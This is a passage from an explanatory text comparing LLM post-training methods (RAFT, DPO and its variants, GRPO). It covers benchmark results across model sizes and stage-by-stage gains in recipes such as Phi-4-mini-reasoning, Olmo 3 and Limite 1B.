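RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning select responses without ranking them. Their losses don't compare good answers with bad ones, so their results can't be counted as results for RRHF or DPO. They are closer to RRHF without its ranking term.

With fresh samples and plenty of problems, selection alone came within a point of GRPO, so a ranking term could add little in that setting unless it took the policy past GRPO. Qu and colleagues' listwise losses beat GRPO by about two points on average. In Chaudhry's setting there is more room for improvement, and comparing right answers with wrong ones might provide some of it, but the study includes no ranking loss. To show the value of ranking in mathematics, a team should compare it with GRPO and with RAFT trained on equally fresh samples.

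### How the order of methods changes with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* includes ranking losses, and its results show that a comparison at one model size settles little. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. IPO and SimPO are the relatives of DPO described earlier.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
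|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO with a token-level loss | 32.5% | 58.0% | not tested |

GRPO led at 1.5 billion parameters, where SimPO came last. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and SFT barely improved on the starting model. The study has no results at that size for online methods such as GRPO, so it can't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead. The main comparison doesn't include PPO at any size.

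GRPO's lead over DPO also depended on which version of GRPO was used. A version that works with whole responses instead of single tokens scored only 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, more than nine points below DPO, although that score comes from a checkpoint after the first pass through the data.

Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters comes from formatting. The scores in the table count an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, SFT's score rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, and SimPO's falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%. (A looser rule can lower a score if it picks out the wrong number.) The gap shrinks from more than nine points to less than one. Formatting had a larger effect at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one.

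The study trained the large models with LoRA adapters and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, and this difference could also have changed how the methods ranked. When the study tried both at 3 billion parameters, SFT, DPO and SimPO each scored about the same either way.

On MATH, a harder test, the differences nearly disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters. SFT scored 27.0%, GRPO 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. With 5,000 test problems, the margin of error is more than a point, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods. None of these models trained on MATH problems, so the result shows only that gains on grade-school problems didn't transfer, and leaves open whether the choice of method matters for hard mathematics.

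None of 19 alternative losses significantly beat DPO, but the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points. The best of them, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO over five runs, which did not meet the strict significance threshold used for 19 comparisons. That gain may have little to do with ranking, because ORPO adds an SFT term to its preference loss and plain SFT scored slightly higher than ORPO at this size.

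### Recipes that use both methods

Developers of reasoning models often train with a ranking loss and then with reinforcement learning. In 2024, Tulu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then PPO against a verifier. Two later reports give scores after each stage, so readers can see what each stage added. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems from contests.

| Model and test | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
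|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B, AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B, MATH-500 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, first trained Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model on correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This left many incorrect solutions to the same problems, which they used for DPO by pairing a correct solution as the preferred response with an incorrect one as the rejected response. They then added reinforcement learning because DPO could learn only from this fixed collection.

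Their first attempts with GRPO were unstable. Correct answers to a single problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, and some hard problems took 128 attempts to get one correct answer. They removed problems whose answers varied too much in length, and for hard problems they kept all the correct answers and an equal number of incorrect ones. With balanced groups, GRPO comes close to online DPO, as it does with two responses.

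For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of fully open models, its developers paired preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from a much weaker model. SFT on the preferred responses alone made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs made it better. This is a clear case of a ranking loss improving a model with data that didn't help when used for imitation.

On LiveCodeBench, DPO added 7.3 points to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, while reinforcement learning added only 0.1. This contrasts sharply with DPO's collapse on CodeContests. One likely reason is that the SFT model could already solve most of the LiveCodeBench problems, so DPO had to improve an existing ability rather than create one. The two responses in each pair also came from models with similar writing styles, which probably left fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

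Although DPO helped elsewhere, it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on following exact instructions from 83.9% to 80.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised that score to 89.0%. Reinforcement learning also kept improving results for longer. When the developers extended it from 750 to 2,300 steps, the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than DPO had brought, while the LiveCodeBench score stayed about the same.

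Scores after each stage don't show that a model needs both DPO and reinforcement learning, because more reinforcement learning might have made up for leaving out DPO. The Olmo developers partly tested this and found that reinforcement learning improved the DPO model more than the SFT model. A fuller test would also give the version without DPO the compute that DPO had used.

Prignano and colleagues' Limite 1B, from November 2026, combines a ranking loss, group-based reinforcement learning and a value model. It has one billion parameters but scores 94.0% on AIME 2026. The team first trained it on 5.5 million solutions by a larger model, then ran a short DPO stage of 140 updates on the mathematics pairs from Olmo 3, with length normalisation applied to DPO's implicit rewards. They followed this with three reinforcement learning runs totalling 461 updates, with short SFT stages before the last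 run.

The first two runs used the group's average reward as the baseline, as Dr. GRPO does. The reward had stopped rising by the end of the second run. For the last run, Prignano and colleagues added a value model, which they first trained for 501 updates while keeping the policy frozen. They expected token-level advantages to matter more as the policy improved, because a good policy's wrong answers may contain only a few bad decisions.
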